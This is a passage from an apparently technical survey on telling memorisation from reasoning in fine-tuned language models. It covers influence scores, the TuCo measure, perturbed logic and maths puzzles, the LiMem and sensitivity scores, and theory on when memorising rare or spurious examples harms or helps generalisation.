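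Meeus and colleagues call the ratio in the last row the Top-1 Influence Margin. A low margin suggests that several examples have much the same effect. They also measured it on models trained on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, another dataset of small images. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, while another training image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two images were visibly near-duplicates. Restricting the search to images with above-median self-influence was sensible because the margin is also low when no example has much effect.

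A training example's influence on new inputs can also reveal duplicates. Feldman and Zhang found that when this influence was above 0.4, the training example and the new input were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

The remedy, as suggested earlier, is to remove the whole group and retrain, because adding up the members' influence scores ignores how the examples overlap. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples:

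effect of removing group S ≈ sum of individual influences + (1/2n²) Σ κ(a, b)

Here κ(a, b) is positive when removing a and removing b would move the weights in directions that affect the answer similarly. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so the correction matters more for larger groups. Corrected sums predicted the results of retraining substantially better than plain sums in six tests on small models, including logistic regression and an image classifier.

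The correction fixes only part of the error, because it accounts for curvature in the quantity the developer is measuring but still uses the first-order estimate of how far the weights move. In the earlier regression with a doubled point, the prediction is a linear function of the weight, so the extra term is zero and the estimate remains about a seventh of the true effect. For a large group of memorised examples, the developer still needs to retrain the model.

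A developer can group all the versions of a puzzle from the start, by including or excluding them together in each retraining subset. In the example of five copies, the expected score for the group is then the full 0.75. The effective number should also count groups. Otherwise, an answer that depends on one puzzle in five versions will appear to depend on five separate examples.

Groups that are too broad create the opposite problem. Removing every three-person puzzle would lower accuracy on three-person puzzles even if the model had learned a general method from them. A group should contain only rewordings of the same puzzle with the same answer, and the developer should compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing the same number of other puzzles.

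### The contribution of fine-tuning as a whole

Low influence scores across the fine-tuning set can also mean that the answer came from pretraining. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) gives a way to examine this for a single prompt. The method needs both the base and fine-tuned models, but no training data.

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which adds its output to a running internal state. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, TuCo gives the current state to the corresponding layer of the base model as well. The base layer's output is the pretraining part, P, and the difference between the two layers' outputs is the fine-tuning part, F. TuCo adds up each part over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compares their lengths:

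TuCo = ‖ΣF‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣF‖)

If the pretraining parts add up to a vector of length 9 and the fine-tuning parts to one of length 3, TuCo is 3/12, or 0.25. With a LoRA adapter, the calculation needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the adapter leaves the base layer.

Nuti and colleagues found much lower TuCo values for ordinary web text than for the kind of conversation that chat models train on, as one would expect. Three types of attack designed to get around safety training also lowered TuCo in seven models, and it was lower still when an attack succeeded. The fine-tuning part also directly affected the models' behaviour. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%.

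A low TuCo on a correctly answered puzzle is a reason to suspect that the answer came mainly from pretraining. Testing the base model on the same puzzle is a useful second check. A high TuCo is harder to interpret, since fine-tuning may have changed the answer's format, taught a method or stored the answer itself. TuCo also measures the size of internal changes, and even a large change may not visibly affect the next token. It cannot identify which fine-tuning examples were responsible, so the influence scores are still needed.

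## Building altered inputs and scoring failures on them

Influence scores and retraining measure how far an answer depends on stored examples. The proposed warning also requires measuring whether the model fails when the problem changes. To do this, a developer alters problems that the model already solves, works out the new correct answers, and checks that the altered versions are no harder than the originals.

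### Changing a problem and recomputing its answer

Xie and colleagues wrote their logic puzzles in a form that a program can solve. Each person in a puzzle makes one statement, built from simple claims that somebody is lying or telling the truth. "And", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if" can join these claims together. If B₁ stands for "person 1 tells the truth" and S₁ for what person 1 says, a solution is any assignment of roles that makes this formula true:

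(B₁ ⇔ S₁) and (B₂ ⇔ S₂) and … and (B_N ⇔ S_N)

The symbol ⇔ means that the two sides are both true or both false. The program tries every assignment (four for two people, 256 for eight) and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one works. About 30% of randomly generated eight-person puzzles pass.

The same program alters a puzzle by replacing a whole statement or a single claim, as described earlier. Here are four possible replacements for Oliver's original statement that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, the first two of which come from Xie and colleagues:

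| Oliver's new statement | Solution | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight | Both are knights | Keep |
| If Oliver is a knight, then Jacob is a knight | Both are knights | Keep |
| Jacob is a knave | Oliver is a knight, Jacob is a knave | Reject, because the stored answer is still right |
| Oliver is a knave and Jacob is a knave | None | Reject |

The program makes up to 2,000 attempts for each puzzle. It always found a valid replacement for a whole statement. Changing a single claim worked for every puzzle with seven or eight people, but for only 76% of those with two. A consistency ratio for single-claim changes therefore leaves out about a quarter of the two-person puzzles, and the omitted puzzles may not be typical.

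Few fine-tuning tasks come with a solver, but for arithmetic a developer can use templates. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns school maths questions into templates, so a program can fill in new names and numbers and calculate the answer. Models' accuracy varied from one set of values to another, which is a good reason to generate several variants of each problem.

Other tasks need people to write the altered inputs. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles by hand. When a model gave a logically valid answer they had not intended, they reworded the puzzle so that they would not count its flaw as a failure of the model. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 PhD students to alter 279 competition maths problems. A second student checked each answer, and the researchers then re-examined every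 problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the students' answer.

### Rewording, renaming, reordering and changes of structure

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) predicts how models that recall answers and models that reason will respond to two kinds of edit. If a small edit changes the meaning of the input, a model that recalls its answer should keep giving the old one, while a model that reasons should adapt. If an edit changes only the wording, the model that recalls may fail, while the model that reasons should be unaffected. Testing with both kinds of edit is therefore more informative than testing with either alone.

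Xie and colleagues used six alterations. This is how they would apply to Oliver and Jacob:

| Alteration | Change to the puzzle | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon names | Oliver becomes Zephyr, Jacob becomes Elowen | Zephyr is a knight, Elowen is a knave |
| New role names | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Oliver is a saint, Jacob is a sinner |
| New order | Jacob's statement comes first | Unchanged |
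| One claim | Oliver calls Jacob a knight | Both are knights |
| Whole statement | Oliver says "If Oliver is a knight, then Jacob is a knight" | Both are knights |
| Swapped roles | Knights lie and knaves tell the truth | Oliver is a knave, Jacob is a knight |

Renaming characters and reordering speakers can help identify what a stored answer depends on. If the model has linked "knight" to the name Oliver, changing the names should cause an error, and if it has stored that the first speaker is the knight, changing the order should cause one.

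The size of the drop usually depends on whether the answer changes. On *DS-1000* (2022), a set of data-science coding problems adapted from Stack Overflow, the performance of OpenAI's Codex-002 fell by 3.4% when the wording changed but the solution stayed the same, and by 9.0% when the solution changed too.

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* makes an even smaller change. It leaves the problem alone and adds a neutral opening to the prompt, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." A model that fails after this addition probably depends on the exact format of its training prompts. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removes the question from a maths problem and leaves only the facts. Some models still gave the expected answer, with the same working as before, which the paper treats as a sign of recall. This is fairly weak evidence,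 because the facts in a school maths problem often leave only one natural thing to calculate.

At the other extreme, an alteration can make the original method useless. Huang and colleagues made two equally small edits to every problem, a simple one that changes only the answer and a hard one that makes the original method fail. One of their problems asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are in consecutive seats, and the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a random order, and the problem asks for the probability that the second presenter sits next to both of the others. The correct answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

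Failing on a simple version suggests that the model stored the answer, but a failure on a hard version may come from a stored method. Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which helped nearly every model with the simple version. With the hard version, this corrected some answers but made others wrong, so most models gained less than five percentage points.

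### Separating recall from difficulty

A model may fail an altered problem only because the new problem is harder. Huang and colleagues took 164 of their problems from the training set of a public benchmark called MATH and 115 from its test set, which gives a natural control group. These are some of their accuracy figures, in per cent:

| Model and source of the problems | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
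|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B, training set | 32.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| MetaMath-13B, test set | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training set | 45.1 | 35.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, test set | 24.3 | 26.1 | 8.7 |
| o1-mini, training set | 93.9 | 93.3 | 79.3 |
| o1-mini, test set | 94.8 | 97.4 | 77.4 |

MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the training-set problems but only 12 of their simple versions. On the test set, it solved 6 of the original problems and 9 of their simple versions. If the simple versions were harder, accuracy should have fallen in both groups, so the drop of 25 percentage points on training-set problems is strong evidence of memorisation. Llama-3.1-8B had a smaller drop of the same kind. The hard versions lowered accuracy in both groups for Llama-3.1-8B and o1-mini, as one would expect from problems that are simply more difficult. The control is imperfect for models with undisclosed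 training data, because the test set is public and they may have trained on it too.

Altering a question can also change its difficulty by accident. *GSM-Symbolic* reports that all 25 models it tested did worse on its variants than on the original questions. But larger numbers make arithmetic harder, so a developer using templates should draw new values from the same range as the old ones. The developer should also compare results question by question and check that the drop is larger than chance would produce.

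Another check is to test the base model on both versions. If it solves the original and altered puzzles equally often, the alterations have probably not made the task harder. This check doesn't work when the base model solves neither, and Llama3-8B scored close to zero on three-person puzzles before fine-tuning. A stronger model can take its place. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the one by Xie and Huang, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved 98% of three-person puzzles and 83% of eight-person ones.

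Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoided the problem by making many of their variants much easier than the originals. Leading models were nearly perfect on the classic puzzles but much worse on the variants, a drop that greater difficulty cannot explain. However, a model might treat a trivial version of a famous riddle as a misprint and answer the original instead.

The models retrained on random halves of the fine-tuning data are a better control than any of these, because models that trained on a given puzzle and models that did not can attempt the same altered version. Suppose 40% of the models that trained on the original solve the altered version, compared with 70% of the others. The altered version is equally difficult for both groups, so apart from chance variation, the 30-point gap must come from training on the original.

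A model's wrong answer can also show whether it is repeating the stored answer to the original puzzle. An altered puzzle with two people has three wrong answers, including the stored one, so a model guessing among them would give the stored answer a third of the time. With eight people there are 255 wrong answers, so a match with the stored answer is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Real mistakes are not random guesses, so a developer should compare the rate of matches with that of models that never trained on the original.

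For most of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, less than 10% of errors matched the answer to the original problem. When they read the responses, they found only one that repeated the model's whole response to the original problem. More often, a model ignored the changed condition, as Claude did with the seating problem. Claude solved that problem in half of its 20 attempts, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind. One attempt per problem is therefore not enough to tell whether a model can solve it.

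### The Knights and Knaves study

Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 training puzzles for each size from three to eight people, and 200 for two people because there are few distinct puzzles of that size. They set aside 100 test puzzles per size. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each size, either on puzzles and answers alone or on puzzles, reasoning steps and answers. A program wrote the reasoning steps by assuming a role for each person in turn and backtracking whenever it reached a contradiction.

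Llama3-8B was fine-tuned using low-rank adaptation with a rank of 32. GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned for five epochs through OpenAI's service, and its training accuracy was measured on 100 puzzles of each size to limit the expense. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right role for every person.

They scored each model with LiMem, short for "local inconsistency-based memorization score":

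LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

LiMem is the share of all puzzles that the model solves in their original form but not after alteration. It includes an accuracy term so that a model that solves no puzzles is not scored as having memorised them. Because a model with low accuracy also gets a low LiMem, a low score is a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

LiMem reached about 50% on eight-person training puzzles. It was generally higher for larger puzzles and higher for Llama3-8B than for GPT-4o-mini. Changing both the structure and the language could raise it further.

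Swapping the roles gave Llama3-8B the highest score, about 80%. Xie and colleagues call this alteration "somewhat adversarial" and do not rely on it for their main conclusions. The high score may come from the association between knights and honesty mentioned earlier, so a developer should report it separately.

LiMem can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Take these invented figures for 1,000 training puzzles:

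| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Consistency ratio | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles solved in both forms | 80 | 500 |
| Puzzles solved only in the original form | 320 | 500 |
| LiMem | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The share of solved puzzles that the model gets wrong after alteration falls from 80% to 50%, but it solves so many more puzzles that the number of failures still grows. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in both models. Anyone looking only at LiMem would conclude that the model was getting worse, so accuracy and the consistency ratio should be reported with it.

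The consistency ratio also depends on the number of variants per puzzle. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each variant independently, it will pass 90% of puzzles when it must solve one variant of each, but only 59% when it must solve all five. Consistency ratios are comparable only if the model must solve the same number of variants per puzzle.

LiMem is above zero on test puzzles too, although the model cannot have stored those during fine-tuning. On puzzles with five or eight people, the consistency ratio was lower for training puzzles than for test puzzles, which suggests that the models had memorised some of the training puzzles. On three-person puzzles, the two ratios were similar. The models' failures on altered three-person puzzles therefore look more like a general weakness than recall of particular puzzles, and the higher LiMem on the training set comes mainly from higher accuracy.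 A developer should always calculate the consistency ratio on unseen puzzles for comparison.

The improvement on unfamiliar puzzle sizes was largest for puzzles of up to six people. Training GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps raised its accuracy on unseen eight-person puzzles from almost zero to 52%. Guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts, and there are about 10²⁴ puzzles of that size, so neither guessing nor stored answers can explain the result. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role, perhaps because the remaining roles were right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every training answer was wrong.

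*Logic-RL* used LiMem to compare training methods on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions raised LiMem quickly and test accuracy only slightly. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised test accuracy much more and left LiMem almost unchanged.

Xie and Huang's team also tried to predict which puzzles a model had memorised. They took the puzzles that a model solved, labelled each one "memorised" if the model failed its altered version and "reasoned" if it passed, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier used word counts and lengths from the puzzle, its worked solution and the model's response. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random memorised puzzle above a random reasoned one. Guessing gives 0.5. For three-person puzzles with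 one claim changed, the results were:

- Llama3-8B, trained on answers: 0.627
- GPT-4o-mini, trained on answers: 0.629
- GPT-4o-mini, trained on reasoning steps: 0.787

A classifier that used Llama3-8B's internal activations instead of text reached 0.70. Since the labels come from the altered puzzles, these figures measure how well the classifier predicts failure, not how well it detects stored examples. They are still a useful benchmark for the proposed warning, because a developer has no reason to compute influence scores for this purpose unless they predict failures better than word counts and text length.

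### Sensitivity scores for code models

Some researchers infer memorisation from how suddenly a model fails when its input is altered. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) call the idea behind this the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which holds that small changes to a memorised input cause an abrupt drop in performance, while performance on other inputs declines gradually. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks, making five increasingly strong alterations to each input. For tasks described in words, they paraphrased the description. For tasks that start from code, they gave random new names to more and more of the variables.

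If m₀ is a model's average performance on the original and m₁ to m₅ are its averages on the five altered versions, then

sensitivity = the largest value of mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁

The published equation defines m as a distance from the correct output, which would make an improvement count as sensitivity. The algorithm in the same paper uses performance, as here. Two invented cases show what the score measures:

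| | m₀ | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ | m₅ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gradual decline | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both models end at 0.4, but only the first gets a high score. Random variation can also raise the score, because it is the largest of five differences. Djiré and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling three answers for each version and repeating the procedure three times.

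Two benchmarks had low scores, although researchers have long suspected that both leaked into training data. On CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their repairs, every model scored below 0.1. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs, scores were between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from this material.

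Other explanations are just as plausible. A model that already does badly on the original has little room to get worse, so it will also have a low score. The alterations left the correct answer unchanged, so a model could pass them all by recognising the code and repeating a stored answer. Djiré and colleagues suggest that many copies of an example in the training data might make a model tolerate noise around it. *Finding Memo* (2022) gives earlier evidence of something similar in machine translation. It replaced words in sentences whose translations a model had memorised, and found that the model could still produce the memorised translation for several of the new sentences.

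High scores are ambiguous too, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may simply lack the knowledge to solve the altered versions. Their results fit this explanation, since scores were higher for writing tests (0.4 to 0.7) than for the easier task of writing code (0.2 to 0.4).

The clearest sign of memorisation was StarCoder's score of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems where the other models scored far lower. According to the paper, StarCoder's training data included APPS, but it also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, on which StarCoder had no comparable peak. The researchers did not know the full training data for most of the models, so they could not check how often the score was right.

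### Why the measure of memorisation must be independent

LiMem and the sensitivity score are reasonable measures of fragility, but using them to test whether memorisation predicts fragility would be circular, as noted earlier.

Suppose a model solves 200 training puzzles and fails the altered versions of 80. Under LiMem, those 80 puzzles count as memorised and the other 120 as solved by reasoning. The failure rate on altered versions is then 100% for memorised puzzles and 0% for the rest, so memorisation appears to predict failure perfectly. The rates would be the same if the model had failed because the altered puzzles were harder, or because it had solved the originals by luck.

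Suppose the developer instead divides the 200 puzzles by their memorisation scores from retraining. If 60 of the 100 puzzles with high scores fail after alteration, and 20 of the 100 with low scores do, the result supports the warning. Forty failures in each group would count against it, whereas with LiMem no result could.

Defining memorisation with one alteration and testing it with another is only a partial solution. If the model also tends to fail the same puzzles after renaming as after a changed claim, the cause could be stored answers or a general weakness on difficult puzzles.

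In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define memorisation as inconsistency on altered questions. They list as an open problem whether this kind of memorisation works the same way inside a model as memorisation defined by removing training examples. If the two were the same, the warning would have strong support, but researchers can establish this only by measuring each separately.

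Attribution provides a separate measurement of memorisation, because memorisation scores and self-influence depend on the training examples in their original form and the model's performance on them. Tests that ask a model to complete a truncated problem, as in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), also don't need altered answers, but they measure recall of text, not the effect of training on a particular example.

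A developer can still reintroduce the circularity by accident. Influence scores depend on choices such as the damping, the layers and the loss. If the developer picks the settings that best predict failures on altered puzzles, and then reports how well the scores predict those same failures, the result will be too favourable. It is safer to choose the settings whose scores agree best with retraining, before looking at any altered puzzles.

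## When relying on memorised data should cause failure

There are theoretical reasons to expect a model to fail on altered versions of problems it has memorised, but also reasons to doubt it. The definition of the memorisation score links it only to accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Linking it to accuracy on altered problems requires further assumptions about what else the model has learned.

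### What follows from the definition

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced the memorisation score and related its average to the gap between training and test accuracy. If the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then

expected average of mem(i) = expected training accuracy with n examples − expected test accuracy with n − 1 examples

The first term of the score, accuracy on an example after training with it, averages to the training accuracy over the dataset. The second term is accuracy on example i after training on the other n − 1 examples. Example i is independent of those examples and comes from the same distribution as the test data, so replacing it with a fresh test example wouldn't change the expected accuracy. This holds for every example, so the expected average of the second term is the expected test accuracy after training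 on n − 1 examples.

The average obeys this identity for any training method. If the method also ignores the order of the examples, the expected score at every position in the dataset equals the gap. (Feldman's lemma, as printed, has its two error terms the wrong way round. The definition gives test error minus training error.)

Suppose a model gets 98% of its training puzzles right and 76% of new ones. If it trained on thousands of puzzles, leaving one out barely changes its test accuracy, so the average memorisation score is about 0.98 − 0.76 = 0.22. Since no score can exceed 1, at least 13% of the training puzzles must score above 0.1. If no score is negative, at most 44% can score 0.5 or more.

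Near-duplicates break the independence assumption, because a removed example is not like a new one if near-copies of it stay in the training data. The average score could then be close to zero even if accuracy were much lower on new puzzles than on the training set.

The identity also doesn't determine how a model responds to altered inputs. Two models could have an average score of 0.22, and one might solve altered training puzzles as often as new ones while the other always repeated the stored answer. An ordinary test set would not reveal this difference, because few new puzzles differ from a training puzzle by only one word.

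### How stored exceptions can hide a shortcut

The best theoretical case for the warning comes from Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. They give the example of a model that has to tell cows from camels. Each input has three parts:

- The core feature is the animal itself, which always goes with the right label.
- The spurious feature is the background. In training, 90% of cows are on grass and 90% of camels are on sand, but in testing the background is unrelated to the animal.
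- The noise is a long list of numbers unique to each example and unrelated to its label.

The background gives a signal five times as strong as the animal does, so the model learns the background first. It soon classifies the cows on grass and the camels on sand correctly but gets the exceptions wrong.

Without noise, the model can fit the exceptions only by using the animal, so further training shifts weight onto this core feature and the model becomes accurate on all kinds of input. With noise, the model can instead fit each exception using the numbers unique to it. Its loss and gradients then fall close to zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like.

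A single training step in a linear model shows why the noise tends to contribute more than the core feature to fitting the exceptions. A step on one example raises that example's score through each feature in proportion to the square of the feature's size. Suppose the core feature has size 1 and the noise consists of 1,000 numbers of typical size 1. A step on one exception then raises its score 1,000 times as much through the noise as through the core feature. The exceptions all share the core feature, so their steps add up through it, but with 50 exceptions the ratio is still 1,000 to 50. The core feature would contribute more only with more than about 1,000 exceptions.

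Bayat and colleagues state a theorem for a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. The number of training examples n grows without limit, the penalty shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n, and the background matches the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. Training accuracy approaches 100% in every case. If the noise vanishes, accuracy on new inputs approaches 100% too. If it doesn't, the model's answer to a new input follows the background with a probability approaching 1, under two further conditions:

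- The noise has many more dimensions than log n, so that different examples have nearly unrelated noise.
- The background signal is much larger than σ√(d/m), where σ is the size of the noise, d its number of dimensions and m the number of examples that fit the shortcut. The model then learns the background first.

With 1,000 dimensions of noise of size 1 and 900 examples that fit the shortcut, σ√(d/m) is about 1.05, and a background signal of 5 is well above that. Such a model would classify new cows on grass correctly but misclassify new cows on sand, despite its perfect training accuracy.

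The proof appears to need more noise dimensions than the theorem requires. One step bounds the overlap between different examples' noise by a multiple of the penalty, but the inequality it uses gives a multiple of one divided by the penalty, which is far larger. This fits the calculation above, where the noise loses its advantage once there are more exceptions than noise dimensions. A fine-tuned language model probably still has enough room to store the exceptions.

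Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, first trains two auxiliary models, each on half of the data, and uses each to predict the labels of the half it has not seen. It then calibrates these held-out probabilities and adds their logarithms to the main model's scores during training. Suppose the held-out prediction gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a cow on grass and 0.1 for a cow on sand. Before the main model has learned anything, the slope of its loss is 0.1 for the cow on grass and 0.9 for the cow on sand. Because the added term already supplies what the background predicts, learning the background does little to reduce the main model's loss.

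Bayat and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning pretrained models on two text datasets and two image datasets. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training (%) | Worst group, memorisation-aware (%) | Average, ordinary training (%) | Average, memorisation-aware (%) |
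|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9 | 74.6 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 69.5 | 74.0 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 72.6 | 88.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.2 | 90.5 | 95.6 | 92.4 |

These runs used group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training. Without those labels, the method reached 73.0% on the worst group in MultiNLI, but only 68.1% in CivilComments, against 67.2% for ordinary training.

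The gains are much smaller for text than for images, and they do not show that reduced memorisation caused them. A rival method, AFR, retrains only the last layer, giving more weight to examples the model predicted poorly. It reached 73.4% on the worst group in MultiNLI and 90.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Feldman and Zhang found that image classifiers do most of their memorising before the last layer, so AFR probably leaves that memorisation in place.

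Bayat and colleagues analysed memorisation only on Waterbirds. They estimated self-influence with TRAK and found higher values for birds on the "wrong" background, such as waterbirds on land. Memorisation-aware training lowered the values overall and made them similar across groups. These results agree with the theory at the group level, but they do not test whether a training image's self-influence predicts failure on altered versions of that image.

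A separate study of Waterbirds supports part of the account. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report these accuracies for a standard image classifier:

| Group | Training (%) | Test (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3 | 97.0 | 0.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6 | 96.3 | 1.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8 | 35.7 | 12.2 |
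| Waterbirds on land | 69.6 | 57.0 | 12.7 |

Applying the identity to each group gives an average memorisation score of about 0.12 or 0.13 for the exceptions and about 0.01 for the rest. Zeroing up to three neurons changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on the exceptions, but by no more than 2.2 on the other groups. Test accuracy on the exceptions stayed relatively stable, which suggests that those neurons had stored particular training images. But the model misclassified more than half of the training images of landbirds on water, and memorisation cannot explain those errors.

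Experiments on very small language models give weaker evidence of the same kind. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained models from scratch on one-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest model, with 1,460 weights, solved all four in every attempt. Models with 5,260 or more weights solved every other problem but none of these four, as expected if spare capacity let them store the training answers. However, four problems make a very small test, and Barron and White reported each model's best result during training, using an evaluation that included those four. The smallest model also failed on nearly all problems with numbers between 10 and 19.

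### Why rare cases need memorising

Feldman argues the opposite, that a model often has to memorise to be accurate. Real data contain many rare kinds of example, such as an unusual species of bird. If a kind appears only once in the training data, the other examples may not be enough to infer its label. The model then has to memorise that one example, or it will probably mislabel new examples of the same kind.

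Memorising an example is worthwhile only if the same kind of example turns up again. Suppose that 100 kinds each make up 1/n of all data, and another 1,000 kinds are each 100 times rarer. In a training set of n examples, about 37 of the more common kinds and 10 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once. Memorising the 37 will help with future inputs, but memorising the 10 is almost useless. A single example doesn't show how common its kind is, so the model has to memorise all 47 to get the benefit.

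Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected share of future data that belongs to a kind, given that it appeared once in training. He works out the cost for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In that case, τ is at least 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Getting them all wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. Guessing among ten classes would save about a tenth of that, which fits Feldman's figure of about 7 points. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%.

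The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. A model should memorise a label if it is the only evidence about a rare kind of example and is more likely right than wrong. When there are many other examples of that kind, memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

In Feldman and Zhang's removal experiments, described earlier, deleting memorised images reduced accuracy more than deleting random ones, which supports the argument for images. Memorisation also mattered less where examples vary less, as the theory predicts. Only 33 of the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits depended strongly on a memorised training image, compared with 888 of 10,000 in CIFAR-100. Zheng and Jiang found that removing memorised examples from the training data of fine-tuned text classifiers also reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

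Preventing memorisation can therefore reduce accuracy. Feldman cites image classifiers trained with differential privacy, which limits any one example's effect on a model. On photographs of house numbers, a model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without differential privacy. Private training also adds random noise, so the limit on memorisation may not account for the whole difference.

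These results don't show that memorising is safe when a problem changes. Feldman assumes that all examples of a kind share one label. A reworded puzzle fits that assumption, but a puzzle with one changed statement doesn't, because it looks like the same kind but has a different answer. Feldman and Zhang searched only for pairs in which a training image helped the model classify a test image of the same class, so they would not have found a memorised image that made the model misclassify a similar image of another class.

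Memorised examples can help a model with unfamiliar inputs when the answer is built from separate parts. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) study a linear model whose target is a sum of feature values. If a training example totals 7 and contains a familiar feature worth 3 and a new one, the new feature must be worth 4. If another example shows that a different rare feature is worth 6, the model can predict 10 for the two together without having seen that combination. Zhou and colleagues prove that this works for most features that appear only once. When the training labels are noisy, their bound on the error grows with the number of once-seen features in the input, because each stored value has its own error.

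They then trained networks to add up the values of three pictures, some of which showed characters that appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each picture separately could predict totals for new combinations. Networks did much worse if they processed all three together, or if a strong penalty on large weights prevented them from memorising. The logic puzzles are less well suited to this kind of recombination, because changing one statement can alter everyone's role.

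A model can also memorise wrong answers without losing its general method. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. The models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved nearly all new sums. A model trained without a particular wrong answer would give the right one, so each of these 2,000 examples should have a memorisation score close to 1. The average score across all 40,000 examples would be about 0.05.

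During training, the models first gave the correct answers to the mislabelled sums and only later switched to the wrong ones. Even then, the correct first digit could often be read from the middle of the network, before the last layers replaced it with the memorised wrong digit. Du and colleagues suggest that when a small change to the input disrupts the memory, the model falls back on the correct calculation. If so, the most memorised examples would be the ones where altering the input improved the answer. Du and colleagues kept the share of wrong labels at 10% or less and expect that a much larger share would eventually destroy the general method.

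### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Fine-tuned language models often store a fact firmly and still fail when a question requires combining it with another one. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between one and eight billion weights on biomedical and academic facts. The base models could answer at most 6% of the training questions beforehand. The study then tested two kinds of new question:

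- Chaining questions link two facts. The model learns that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and has to say which drug targets proteins expressed in embryos.
- Intersection questions ask what two facts have in common. The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and also carries propiolactone, and has to say which protein carries both.

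These are results for biomedical facts after 50 epochs of training with low-rank adapters, 1,000 facts at a time:

| Model | Trained facts (%) | Intersection (%) | Chaining (%) | Chaining after patching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 79.3 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 77.4 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 87.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 79.5 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

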